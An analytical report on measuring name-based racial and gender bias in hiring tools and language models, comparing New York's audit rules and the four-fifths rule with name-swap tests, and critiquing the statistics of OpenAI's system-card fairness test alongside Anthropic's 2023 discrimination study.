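For tools that give scores instead of decisions, New York's rules require the auditor to find the median score of the whole sample and compare the share of each group that scores above it. This removes the problem of the scale, but it makes the result depend on how tightly the scores are bunched. With a standard deviation of 0.20, a gap of 0.01 between two groups of equal size gives shares of about 49% and 51%, and an impact ratio of 0.96. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the shares are about 40% and 60%,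 and the ratio is 0.67. In the extreme case, the texts are identical apart from the name, every White-associated name scores 0.51 and every Black-associated name scores 0.50, and the ratio is zero. A name-swap study is closer to that extreme than a pool of real applicants is, so its impact ratios are not comparable with those in a published audit.

The legal rules also measure something different from a name swap. They compare the rates at which a procedure selects real applicants from different groups, who differ in education and experience. A name swap tests whether changing only the name alters the result for otherwise identical applicants. A tool that ignores names could still fail the four-fifths rule because it rewards degrees from certain universities, while a tool that takes 0.01 off the score for every Black-associated name could pass easily. With scores spread as in the running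 example and a cut-off at the average, the gap would have to reach about 0.05 before the ratio of selection rates fell below 0.80.

In legal terms, a name-swap gap looks more like disparate treatment, in which race itself affects the decision, than disparate impact. The law sets no minimum size for disparate treatment comparable to the four-fifths threshold. It does require a decision about someone's job and usually proof that race was a motive, a concept that is hard to apply to a classifier.

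### What developers report

Developers choose their own standards. OpenAI still runs a version of the First-Person Fairness test, which its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes. The user gives a name, the model greets the user by it, and the user then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o judges whether the answers differ in ways that reflect a harmful stereotype. The test compares names more common among men, such as Brian, with names more common among women, such as Ashley, but does not compare race-associated names.

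The set contains more than 600 requests that OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini had often given biased answers to them. OpenAI describes them as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10. The resulting measure, harm_overall, is meant to estimate how much the rate of biased answers differs between male and female names in normal use. OpenAI charts its models' results, but the accompanying text gives no values, margin of error or level that a model must stay below.

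A margin of error would matter with a set of this size. Suppose each of 600 requests supplied one comparison, and the judge found a stereotype in 6% of them and the reverse in 4%. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 4.5. Dividing by 10 gives 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.45. Two models could therefore differ by a tenth of a point on the chart by chance alone.

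Dividing by 10 adds an uncertainty that testing more requests would not remove. The requests were selected using GPT-4o mini's failures, so they are hard for that model. They may be no harder than ordinary requests for a later model with different weaknesses, and dividing by 10 would then make that model's bias look ten times smaller than it is. The set is better for checking whether old faults have returned than for estimating how often a new model stereotypes its users.

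OpenAI does report uncertainty elsewhere in the same document, and could have done the same for the fairness results. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce prohibited content, it replayed real conversations and compared the new model with its predecessor, using a significance threshold of 0.1 and no correction for multiple comparisons. That standard is lenient but sensible for a warning system, where missing a real problem is worse than raising a false alarm. By this test, sexual content that violated the rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and met its safety bar.

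OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no section on bias, and its references do not include the fairness study. OpenAI may still run the test, but outsiders cannot use it to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier models.

The nearest equivalent from another developer is Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote prompts for 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, gender and race. They either stated race and gender or signalled them with a name. Without countermeasures, Claude 2 tended to favour women and people who were not White over White men, and the effects were smaller when only a name carried the information. Unlike the fairness test in OpenAI's system card, this study covered race and measured decisions directly. It also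 counted both favouring a group (positive discrimination) and disfavouring it (negative discrimination) as discrimination, and tested instructions that reduced both.
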